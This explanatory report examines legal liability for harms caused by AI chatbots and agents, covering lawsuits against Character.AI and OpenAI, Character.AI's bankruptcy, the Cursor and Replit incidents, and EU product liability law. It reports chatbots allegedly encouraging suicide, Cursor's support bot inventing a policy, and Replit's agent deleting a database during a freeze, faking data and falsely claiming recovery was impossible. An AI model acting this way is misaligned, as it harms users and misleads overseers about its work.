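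*In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* lists Garcia's claims as product liability, negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment, and violation of Florida's deceptive trade practices law. Garcia (2025) later told a US Senate subcommittee that such chatbots have a memory that builds a psychiatric profile of the children who use them.

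The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but on 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead. Her rulings were preliminary, because at that stage an American judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

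On free speech, Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report published by the Free Speech Center. She left the question open, though some headlines described this as a ruling that chatbot output is not protected. She also held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. Futurism reports that she dismissed the claim over intentional infliction of emotional distress but let Garcia pursue product liability claims against all four defendants.

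The case never went to trial, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families for undisclosed amounts. By then Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, probably in part because of the lawsuits. But no court decided what the company had known or whether the app was defective, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which other judges are free to follow or ignore.

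### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that their son began using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it, and that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts, helped him plan his death and discouraged him from telling them.

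The parents object to OpenAI's design decisions as well as to individual replies. They allege that the company shortened its safety tests to release the GPT-4o model in May 2024, and gave it a memory and a sympathetic manner that made users dependent on it. They say OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, yet no one stepped in and the conversations continued. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

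On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it wanted to improve. The company acknowledged that these safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A month later it introduced parental controls.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also relied on its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI argued that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse" of the service.

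This defence is stronger as an argument about causation than about contract. If a user deceives a system to get past a safeguard, the company can fairly claim that the safeguard was reasonable and that the user defeated it. But a rule against discussing self-harm cannot protect a person who is already thinking about it, and a company that monitors for such messages expects to receive them. In product liability law, misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if it was unforeseeable, though a jury may reduce damages for the user's share of the fault. The contract is also hard to enforce against a minor, and the parents' own wrongful death claim does not arise from an agreement they made with OpenAI. Under the terms, as with the warnings Elish's work helps to explain, blame falls on the person with the least control over the system.

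No jury appears to have heard the case by early December 2026. In January a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, ordered that about a dozen similar California cases, including Raine, be coordinated so that one judge could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he paused the cases until a trial judge was appointed. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen cases by late July, that the families' lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

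In one of the coordinated cases, the estate of Suzanne Adams, who may never have used ChatGPT, alleges that the chatbot contributed to her killing by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who then died by suicide. His own estate has sued separately in federal court. OpenAI wanted the federal case paused until the Adams case, in state court, was decided, but a judge refused in April 2026 because there was "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue (Daily Journal, 2026). OpenAI may therefore have to defend its conduct towards the same user in two courts, which could reach different conclusions.

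### Product or service

A family can sue under strict liability only if the chatbot counts as a product. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that Character.AI is a service that produces ideas and expression. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) supports them. Two people became seriously ill after relying on a guidebook to identify edible mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because product liability law covers the physical book and not the ideas in it.

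The same court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, since pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. The families' best argument is that a chatbot is also such a tool. A company designs it, tests it and supplies the same system to millions of people, and the features the families complain about would be dangerous whatever views the characters expressed. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from lawyers on Garcia's side, says the central issue is whether the language model itself is a defective product that foreseeably harms young people.

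Conway's distinction between the app's design and the ideas it expresses works well for an age check or a limit on how long a child can use the service, but less well for the model. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user results from training, which looks like design, but the user experiences it only through words. Excluding every claim that involves words would leave the families with few claims, and a court that treated all wording as design would be abandoning the distinction.

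In California, classifying a chatbot as a product also affects who has the burden of proof and what evidence a jury can hear. Families can argue that a product's design is defective because its risks outweigh its benefits. Once they show that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps families who cannot see how the company weighed those risks. California courts also exclude evidence of later repairs when it is offered to prove negligence, but have allowed it in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). A jury could therefore hear about OpenAI's parental controls as evidence of a defect only if the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product.

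The Hangzhou court classified a chatbot as a service. Under EU legislation, software is a product and medically recognised psychological harm can count as damage. American courts still have to decide these questions case by case.

### Whether the output is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits lawsuits over speech as well as laws against it. American courts have rejected claims that songs, films and games caused deaths, partly because artists could not work freely if they were liable for how every vulnerable person reacted. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, argues that the same principle should have ended Garcia's lawsuit and calls Conway's analysis of the issue cursory. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticises the ruling.

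The best argument for protecting chatbot output is that a person who asks about politics or religion has an interest in receiving the answer, even if nobody wrote it. Without that protection, a government could ban chatbot answers that criticise it. Conway's recognition of users' rights partly addresses this concern.

Garcia's side can reply that free speech protects people who have something to express, and that nobody at Character.AI chose or knew of the sentences her son received. Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The companies' position is also hard to reconcile with the argument in the clinic's case that nobody controlled the chatbot's replies, because a company that claims the output as its own expression makes it harder to deny responsibility for it.

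Even if the output is speech, the families could still win. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide, and rejected her free-speech defence. Unlike a song released to the public, her words were addressed to one person whose condition she knew. A chatbot's replies are also addressed to one person, but Carter knew what she was doing in a way that a company whose employees never read the conversation did not.

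In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman warns against reading too much into early victories. He writes that these victories may give families false hope, or that enough lawsuits may follow to destroy the AI industry.

### What caused the death

Suicide usually has several causes, and many of the users in these cases were at risk before they used the chatbot. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so they don't treat an earlier wrong by someone else as the legal cause of the death. They make exceptions, for example when a hospital has taken responsibility for a patient and so has a duty to prevent the patient's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court refused to extend that duty to church counsellors who had advised a suicidal young man. OpenAI can argue that the maker of a general-purpose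 chatbot has even less of a duty than a counsellor.

OpenAI can also argue that some deaths would follow chatbot conversations by coincidence. The World Health Organization estimates that about 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or 9 in every 100,000. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If their risk matched the global rate, about 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A user's death after discussing suicide with ChatGPT therefore does little to prove that the chatbot caused the death.

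Even if a chatbot raises the risk of death, it may still be hard to prove that it caused a particular one. Suppose that, among a large group of users in similar circumstances, ten would have died without the chatbot and fifteen died with it. The chatbot caused five of the fifteen deaths, but a family with only this figure could show just a one-in-three probability that it caused their relative's death. Civil courts require a probability of more than one in two, so all fifteen families could lose.

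The families respond that they have much more than statistics. A stored conversation can show whether the user was hesitating, whether the chatbot discouraged him from seeking help, and how he responded. Lawyers who sued over songs had no comparable record. The law also generally holds a defendant responsible for harming a vulnerable person even if a healthier one would have been unaffected, so a user's earlier suicidal thoughts do not by themselves defeat the claim.

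Those thoughts can even support the claim that the danger was foreseeable. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A company that knows this must expect users at risk to need its safeguards every day. Foreseeability helps establish a duty and a defect, but the family still has to show that a better safeguard would probably have changed the outcome. The records can support either side, as OpenAI relies on the replies that urged Adam to seek help and his parents rely on those they say did the opposite.

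### What states can obtain

A state can avoid much of this dispute by suing over how a company described its product. In June 2026 Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October eight more sued in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Iowa's attorney general accuses OpenAI of lying when it calls ChatGPT safe. OpenAI replied that its protections for young people lead the industry, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for all AI companies.

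| | A family's lawsuit | A state's consumer protection lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant has to prove | That a defect or carelessness caused this death | That the company misled or unfairly treated consumers, usually without tracing one person's injury |
| Evidence available before suing | Mainly the messages the user left | Documents and sworn answers that the state can demand |
| Arbitration clause | May force the case out of court | Does not bind the state |
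| Usual result | Damages, often through a confidential settlement | Penalties, refunds and orders to change the product, generally in public |
| Who receives the money | The family | Mostly the state, unless the court orders refunds |

Penalties can grow quickly because many laws set them per violation. Arizona allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so if a court counted each of 1,000 misled residents as a separate wilful violation, the maximum would be $10 million. Newsroom America reports that the same legal strategy had won $942 million from Meta. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) notes that Meta had also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

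An order to change the product may matter more to future users than the money, as the order against the Hamm clinic did. A family can ask for such an order too, as the Raines have, but a family that needs compensation may have to accept a settlement without one. A state has less reason to give up the order in exchange for money. However, its officials may lose interest after an election, and a penalty paid to the state doesn't compensate a bereaved parent. Family and state lawsuits work best together, provided the company can afford both.

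### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Lawsuits were only one cause. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that listed high costs first and "potential litigation related liabilities" second. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

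The bankruptcy filing automatically stopped private lawsuits against the company. Families with pending claims must now submit them to the bankruptcy court by a deadline. A federal trial court can still decide how much a death or injury claim is worth, but a family that wins has to share the available money with other creditors. Families who received their settlement money in early 2026 can probably keep it, but anyone still owed an instalment is now a creditor.

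Government lawsuits that protect public safety or consumers may continue during a bankruptcy. A state can still get a court order or have a court set a penalty, but it can collect the penalty only through the bankruptcy case.

People who have not yet sued are in a worse position because they may miss the deadline. Character.AI told the court that its roughly 163 million current and past users were not creditors, and that even emailing them all would cost too much. It planned to inform them through its blog and platform, according to *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026). A parent who does not use Character.AI, and does not know that their child did, is unlikely to see either notice.

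At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which an investment fund had set up less than three weeks earlier, won the app, brand and AI models with a bid the company valued at over $32 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney bid $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology and for "certain Company claims". Both sales need the court's approval, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

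### Who is paid first

American bankruptcy law broadly ranks claims in this order:

1. Lenders with security, from the property pledged to them
2. The costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers, bankers and bills for running the business since it filed
3. Certain priority debts, such as some unpaid wages and taxes
4. Ordinary creditors without security, including families with injury and death claims, and most suppliers
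5. In a liquidation, fines and punitive damages
6. Shareholders

Some suppliers can be paid before the families. The company asked to pay up to $2.5 million of old debts to the firms that store its data and run its platform, because it could not operate without them. These payments may benefit everyone if they preserve the value of the business, but bereaved families don't have similar leverage because they have no service to withhold.

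The two winning bids would bring in $44.7 million in cash. If losses had continued at the reported rate until the planned closing around 31 December, they would have equalled about half that sum. Costs may have fallen since, partly because Disney had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees (Stenlund, 2026, *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*). If $20 million remained for ordinary creditors with claims totalling $100 million, each would receive 20 cents on the dollar, and a family awarded $5 million would get $1 million.

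A ruling that the app is a product, that its words are not protected speech and that it caused the death would not change the percentage of an award that a bankrupt company can pay. Insurance could, because a liability policy may pay claimants separately from the company's other creditors. How much the policy pays depends on its limit and on whether it excludes claims involving AI. Requiring companies that offer chatbots to children to carry insurance would address this problem more directly than strict liability, which makes an award easier to win but does not make a bankrupt company able to pay it.

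### Whether the buyer, Disney or Google can be pursued

The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Buyers would pay less if old lawsuits came with the business, and the lower price would hurt every creditor. In 2003 the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges held that American Airlines had bought Trans World Airlines free of earlier discrimination claims. Smirks and Pangs will therefore probably not be liable for deaths before the sale, except for any liabilities it agreed to take on. Its opening offer included some liabilities, but Faisal does not specify which.

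The protection does not cover what the buyer does with the app after the sale, and families may be able to challenge the order if nobody properly told them about it. In 2016 another federal appeals court let some car owners sue the company that had bought General Motors' business, because the old company knew or should have known about a dangerous ignition switch but had not notified the owners directly of the sale. A family that learned of the bankruptcy too late could make a similar argument about the blog posts, although the Delaware court would not have to follow that decision.

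State attorneys general have focused on what the buyer will do. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any sale of the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the standard contract the company offered bidders. The states later moved to block the sale, and the company now says that the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s. The buyer will still receive adults' conversations. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, recalls that a chatbot posing as a therapist had told a tester that anything shared would stay "just between you and me". The chatbot had no way to keep that promise, just as the Hangzhou chatbot had no way to pay the money it offered.

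Disney is an unlikely defendant in suits over the earlier deaths because it became a customer and bidder long afterwards. The unspecified claims it is buying belong to the company, not to the families. If they include a claim against Disney, perhaps over its hiring of the company's staff, the purchase would remove a possible source of money for creditors. The proposed sale order also contains releases, but the Supreme Court held in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) that a bankruptcy plan generally cannot release third parties from other people's claims without those people's consent.

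That decision matters most for Google and the founders. They have not filed for bankruptcy, the automatic stop on lawsuits does not normally cover them, and Google can pay any likely award in full. Families who settled with Google cannot sue it again, but others can argue, as Conway allowed, that Google supplied a component of the product and helped Character.AI cause the harm.

Google has denied creating, designing or managing the app. Families would have to prove that it was involved during the period relevant to their case. In August 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, but Sewell Setzer had died six months earlier. Evidence of Google's involvement before his death would have to come from the founders' previous work at Google and the computing services Google supplied.

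## Cursor and Replit: failures settled by the company's goodwill

In 2025, two American companies that develop AI programming tools made amends to customers without a lawsuit. Cursor's support chatbot had invented a rule about logging in, and Replit's coding agent had deleted a customer's database. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as running commands or buying things, as well as answering questions. Both companies responded within days, whereas Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada lasted almost fifteen months.

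### A login rule that did not exist

Cursor is a program for writing code with AI. In April 2025 it logged some customers out when they switched to another computer. One of them emailed support and got a reply signed "Sam". According to eWeek, the reply described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was a chatbot, and Cursor had no such rule.

The customer posted about it on Reddit and on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Many developers work on several machines, so the rule would have made Cursor much less useful to them. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes a wave of cancellations, though nobody has published a number. The chatbot had given other customers the same false answer, according to a New York Times report included in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*.

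Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, replied on Reddit that "we have no such policy" and apologised. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes a report by The Register, gives the real cause as a timing fault that created unwanted sessions on slow connections. Anysphere has since fixed the fault. Truell also said the company had refunded the developer who raised the issue and was now labelling AI-written support emails.

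The false answer hid a real bug, because a customer who believed Sam had no reason to report one. Customers can now see from the label that software wrote the reply, but the label doesn't help them check whether the reply is correct. Only Anysphere knows its own login rules, so a customer who doubts the chatbot still has to reach a human.

The error probably harmed Anysphere more than it harmed any one customer. A subscriber could cancel and use a competing program, while Moffatt had already paid for two flights when the airline refused the refund. Being able to leave gave Cursor's customers leverage that most people in the earlier cases lacked.

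### A deleted database and a false report that nothing could be saved

Jason Lemkin is a software investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days making an app on Replit, where users describe what they want and an agent writes and runs the code. The Stack reports that the agent used two of Anthropic's Claude models.

TechTarget dates the first serious trouble to 17 July, when Lemkin complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. He had also ordered a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. SaaStr's own account counts eleven warnings in capital letters. By 18 July the agent had nevertheless deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

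Lemkin discovered the loss afterwards. According to Tom's Hardware, he asked the agent whether it had deleted the database during the freeze, and it confirmed that it had. Its explanation, that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, deserves no more trust than the excuses ChatGPT gave WildChat's users.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version. Replit had a rollback function that returns a project to an earlier state, and LatestLY quotes Lemkin's post that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin with recovering the records, while a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

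SaaStr's account identifies two design faults. Replit used one database both for testing and for live data, so an agent working on a test version could destroy real records. The agent also had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which helps explain its false answer about recovery. SaaStr concedes it had never imagined that testing and live data shared a database.

The Stack is less sympathetic to Lemkin, calling the app a "pet project" and pointing out that Replit's introductory guide described rollback, including its effect on databases. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, but Lemkin had less reason to trust the agent than Moffatt had to trust the airline, because the day before he had accused it of inventing data. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

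On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund "for the trouble" and an investigation. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the change was due to reach all users automatically within weeks. Replit's documentation now describes agent sessions as connected to the test database.

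Replit also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted it would enforce a freeze once the agent could make changes again.

Separating the databases is a much better safeguard than a warning in capital letters. A warning is just more text in the model's input, and the model may still generate the forbidden command. If the agent has no access to the live database, that command fails. Replit could separate the databases without altering Anthropic's models, just as the Hamm clinic could filter its chatbot's replies, so Replit was better placed than Anthropic to prevent the loss.

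### What changes when the system acts

A false answer usually does harm only after a person acts on it. Cursor's customers could ask other users about the login rule before they cancelled, and a reader who doubts a chatbot's legal advice can call a lawyer. But when an agent deletes a file or places an order, the harm may be complete before the user knows about it. An apology or a corrected answer doesn't restore the file or cancel the order, and by then it may be impossible to do either.

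Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied how such failures change as systems do more on their own. They searched two public databases with 3,754 reports of AI incidents and kept 695 after removing duplicates and irrelevant cases. Two researchers described what had gone wrong in a random 200 and grouped the descriptions into types, which they revised more than sixteen times. They then independently classified a fifth of the incidents and largely agreed.

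They also recorded how autonomous the system was in each incident. Autonomy was low if the user took part in each step, and high if the system led and the user only delegated the task, approved proposals or saw the result. An incident could belong to several types.

| Stage | Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the task | User does not know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
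| | User cannot tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| | User cannot see what the system is doing | 19 | 19 |
| | User cannot easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| | System does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| After an error | Nobody notices before it affects something else | 114 | 38 |
| | The error is visible, but too late to stop | 6 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a human fails | 25 | 17 |
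| | Nobody can undo or properly correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts from the system's role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| | Old permissions extend to new tasks | 16 | 28 |
| | User becomes dependent on the system | 49 | 5 |

High-autonomy and low-autonomy incidents differ most in how often errors become visible too late to stop. This happened in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%), but only 6 of the 453 low-autonomy ones (1%). Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about how common each type is, because the databases depend on what journalists and users report. High-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so some differences may come from newer products. A check of 280 records that the search had passed over found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests the search missed about 230 incidents overall, though none of the 23 required a new type.

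Replit is one of the study's examples of a case in which the user could not limit the system. Cursor is listed under "unclear role" because customers took an email from Sam, its chatbot, for an official statement by a person. It also counts as high autonomy because no employee took part in the replies. Autonomy in this sense means working without supervision, so it can be high even for a chatbot that only wrote emails and could mislead people but not delete anything.

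Wang and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends heavily on how a company sets up the system, and less on the model alone. All twelve types occurred at both levels of autonomy, so they argue that reducing autonomy changes the form of a failure but does not rule it out. That change can still greatly reduce the harm to the user. In one of their examples, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A system that could only search would at worst have produced a bad list.

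Two data losses from 2026 show how little time a user may have to intervene. In one, a coding agent in Cursor was doing routine work for the software company PocketOS when it used an access key that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete live data. In about nine seconds, it erased the company's live database and the backups stored with it. Lemkin got his records back because his backups survived, but PocketOS had lost the copies it needed for a quick recovery.

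In the other, a director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect, and she had to end the program from her computer. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Her job was to make AI systems follow human intentions, so lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the failure. OpenClaw is free, open-source software, so there was no subscription to refund.

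Some users cannot tell what has gone wrong. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) describes a beginner who rebuilt an app three times because she could not read the generated code well enough to find the fault. Coding agents attract people who can't program, and those people are the least able to check the agents' work.

### An agent that orders ten lamps instead of one

When an agent buys the wrong thing, contract law decides whether the buyer has to pay. The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each action, so the term covers both a shop's automated checkout and a customer's AI shopping agent.

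Section 14 of the Act allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or read the terms. Without this rule, a shop could not rely on any automated order. Section 10 lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent cancel the transaction if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must promptly report the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

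If a customer wants one $60 lamp but the shop receives an order for ten and charges $600, the result depends on whose error it was.

| Who turned one lamp into ten | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The customer, typing "10" at the shop's checkout | The customer can cancel if there was no chance to review the order |
| The shop's own AI assistant | The customer asked for one lamp and has a good argument that there was no agreement to buy ten |
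| The customer's AI agent | The customer is probably bound, unless the ordinary law of mistake or the shop's returns policy helps |

The Act's right to cancel refers to an error "made by the individual". Read literally, that doesn't cover a customer who gave the right instruction to an agent that then made the mistake. The customer could fairly reply that if the law treats the agent's order as the customer's own act, it should treat the agent's error the same way. But most online shops show a page for reviewing the order, and if the agent clicked through it, the shop would say that it had offered a chance to correct the error.

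The dispute would then be about whether an opportunity given to the agent counts as one given to the customer. If the shop couldn't tell that software was placing the order, it has the better argument, because it did nothing unusual and the customer chose the agent and could have required it to ask before paying. The answer should be different if the shop invites AI agents to order and gives them no way to obtain their users' confirmation.

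Even a customer with the right to cancel could lose it by keeping the one lamp they wanted, because the Act doesn't let anyone cancel after benefiting from the goods. The safest course is to return all ten and order again.

If section 10 gives no right to cancel, the ordinary law of mistake applies under the Act. American courts may release a buyer from a one-sided mistake if it had a serious effect, the buyer did not accept the risk of it, and either the seller had reason to know of it or enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. Ten lamps are a plausible order from a small hotel, so the shop might not suspect a mistake, but it would have reason to suspect one if the order were for a thousand lamps sent to a private flat.

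An automated shop may have no employee who could notice a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a trading platform led programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when writing the software, found no knowledge of a mistake, and did not let the platform undo the trades. American courts need not follow this decision, but if one did, shops would benefit from automation, because the people who programmed the checkout knew nothing about the customer's order.

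A generous returns policy usually helps the buyer more than any of these arguments. In the European Union, consumers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but American law has no general equivalent. The customer could also ask the agent's provider to cover the cost of returning nine lamps, but OpenAI's terms make users responsible for purchases its agent makes.

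None of these rules would have helped Lemkin, because deleting a database is not a purchase. He would have needed a claim against Replit for breach of contract or carelessness. European law on lost data is a separate matter.

### Refunds for customers with an audience

Goodwill has advantages over a lawsuit. Neither Lemkin nor the Cursor customer had to prove carelessness or pay a court fee, and a small refund would not have justified hiring a lawyer. A company that wants to keep its customers may also fix more than a court would order. Replit gave every user a safer database, whereas the Hamm court only prohibited three false statements.

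A company's incentive to make amends depends on how many people see the complaint. Suppose a company charges $20 a month and a complaint on a popular forum leads 500 customers to cancel. The company loses $10,000 in monthly revenue, so refunding $20 and apologising is an easy decision. If the same customer complains privately, their loss is the same, but refusing the refund puts only one subscription at risk.

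The known facts about Cursor and Replit fit this pattern. Both customers posted in public before a founder or chief executive answered, and Lemkin already had a large following among people who buy software. Truell announced a refund for the developer who had raised the issue, although the chatbot had misinformed several people.

Other Cursor customers describe a different experience. Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a health care start-up, told Sharon Goldman that support had sent her the same stock reply several times without solving her problem, and she stopped using the product. In *Cursor customer support is really bad?*, a thread on the company's forum, a customer in Hong Kong complains of losing access to some models without notice. The customer says an employee posted an AI-written answer and locked the discussion. These are one-sided accounts of different problems, and companies surely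 grant many refunds that nobody hears about, but a customer without an audience cannot count on getting one.

Both companies could also settle cheaply. Anysphere had to withdraw a false rule and refund a subscription. SFist (2025) reports that Replit offered a refund to Lemkin, whose data had survived. SaaStr had put more than 100 hours into the project, and at $50 an hour that work alone would be worth more than $5,000. If the data had been gone for good, a refund of Replit's fees would probably have covered only a small part of the loss, and the company would have had more reason to dispute who was at fault.

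Companies rarely extend goodwill to people who are not their customers. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a gym's waiting list while testing the booking system, and could not put them back. That member had no contract with the agent's provider and no subscription to cancel, and might never learn why they lost their place.

A company could give customers a right to a remedy by promising in its terms to restore lost data or refund those who act on its chatbot's false answers. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, reports that two months after Truell's apology, Cursor instead added to the terms for its main product that users bear all the risks of using its AI's code suggestions.

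## The EU product liability directive and California's bar on blaming the AI

From 9 December 2026, EU law overrides terms like Cursor's for some kinds of harm. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) makes companies strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems, as they have long been for goods such as kettles and cars. A more limited California law, which took effect in January 2026, stops companies from arguing in court that their AI caused the harm on its own. Neither law would have given Jake Moffatt, who overpaid for two flights, a new claim.

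The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that companies first place on the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that an older product may come under the new rules if a later modification or update changes it substantially. Unless product safety law sets another threshold, a change is substantial if it alters what the product does in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases or changes the danger. Correcting the opening hours a chatbot gives would not count, but giving an old chatbot the power to place orders might.

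### Who counts as the manufacturer

Januschewsky (2026) recalls in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product. The directive counts it as one, whether it is on a device, in the cloud or on subscription, and treats the provider of an AI system as the manufacturer. A free chatbot also counts as a product if a company offers it as part of its business. Free and open-source software is exempt only if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

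Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer that a tall bookcase doesn't need to be fixed to the wall, and the bookcase falls and breaks the customer's arm. The vendor that built the chatbot is its manufacturer. The model provider is liable too if its model was a defective component. The shop probably also counts as a manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who has a product made for them or puts their own name on it.

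Each liable company owes the customer the full amount, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves, so the customer need not work out whether the model, the vendor's instructions or an old policy page caused the error. The model provider can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions, such as the instruction to give short, definite answers.

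If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If the customer can't find a responsible company in the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the customer's request. This matters for chatbots because many model providers are American or Chinese.

### What makes a chatbot defective

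A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A chatbot that gives useless answers is not defective for that reason alone, because the test concerns safety rather than performance. Courts consider the product's design and presentation, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users.

Several arguments from the earlier cases would be weaker under the directive. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the notices that helped the Hangzhou company and OpenAI would not be enough. Foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse, such as children's predictable behaviour, which weakens OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This directly answers the problem of Matthias's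 adaptive lift, because the manufacturer pays whether or not it deserves blame.

One dangerous answer does not necessarily prove a defect. If a chatbot gives safe advice about furniture 99,999 times in 100,000, a court has to decide whether the public can expect better. Under strict liability, the court does not ask whether the company was careful, but deciding how safe a chatbot should be can lead to much the same argument about testing and safeguards. A better model or a later update does not by itself prove that the old version was defective. This reduces the risk that companies will delay repairs for fear of creating evidence against themselves.

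A harder problem is that the directive does not count information as a product, and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. An Austrian newspaper, *Krone*, had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the information and not in the printed paper.

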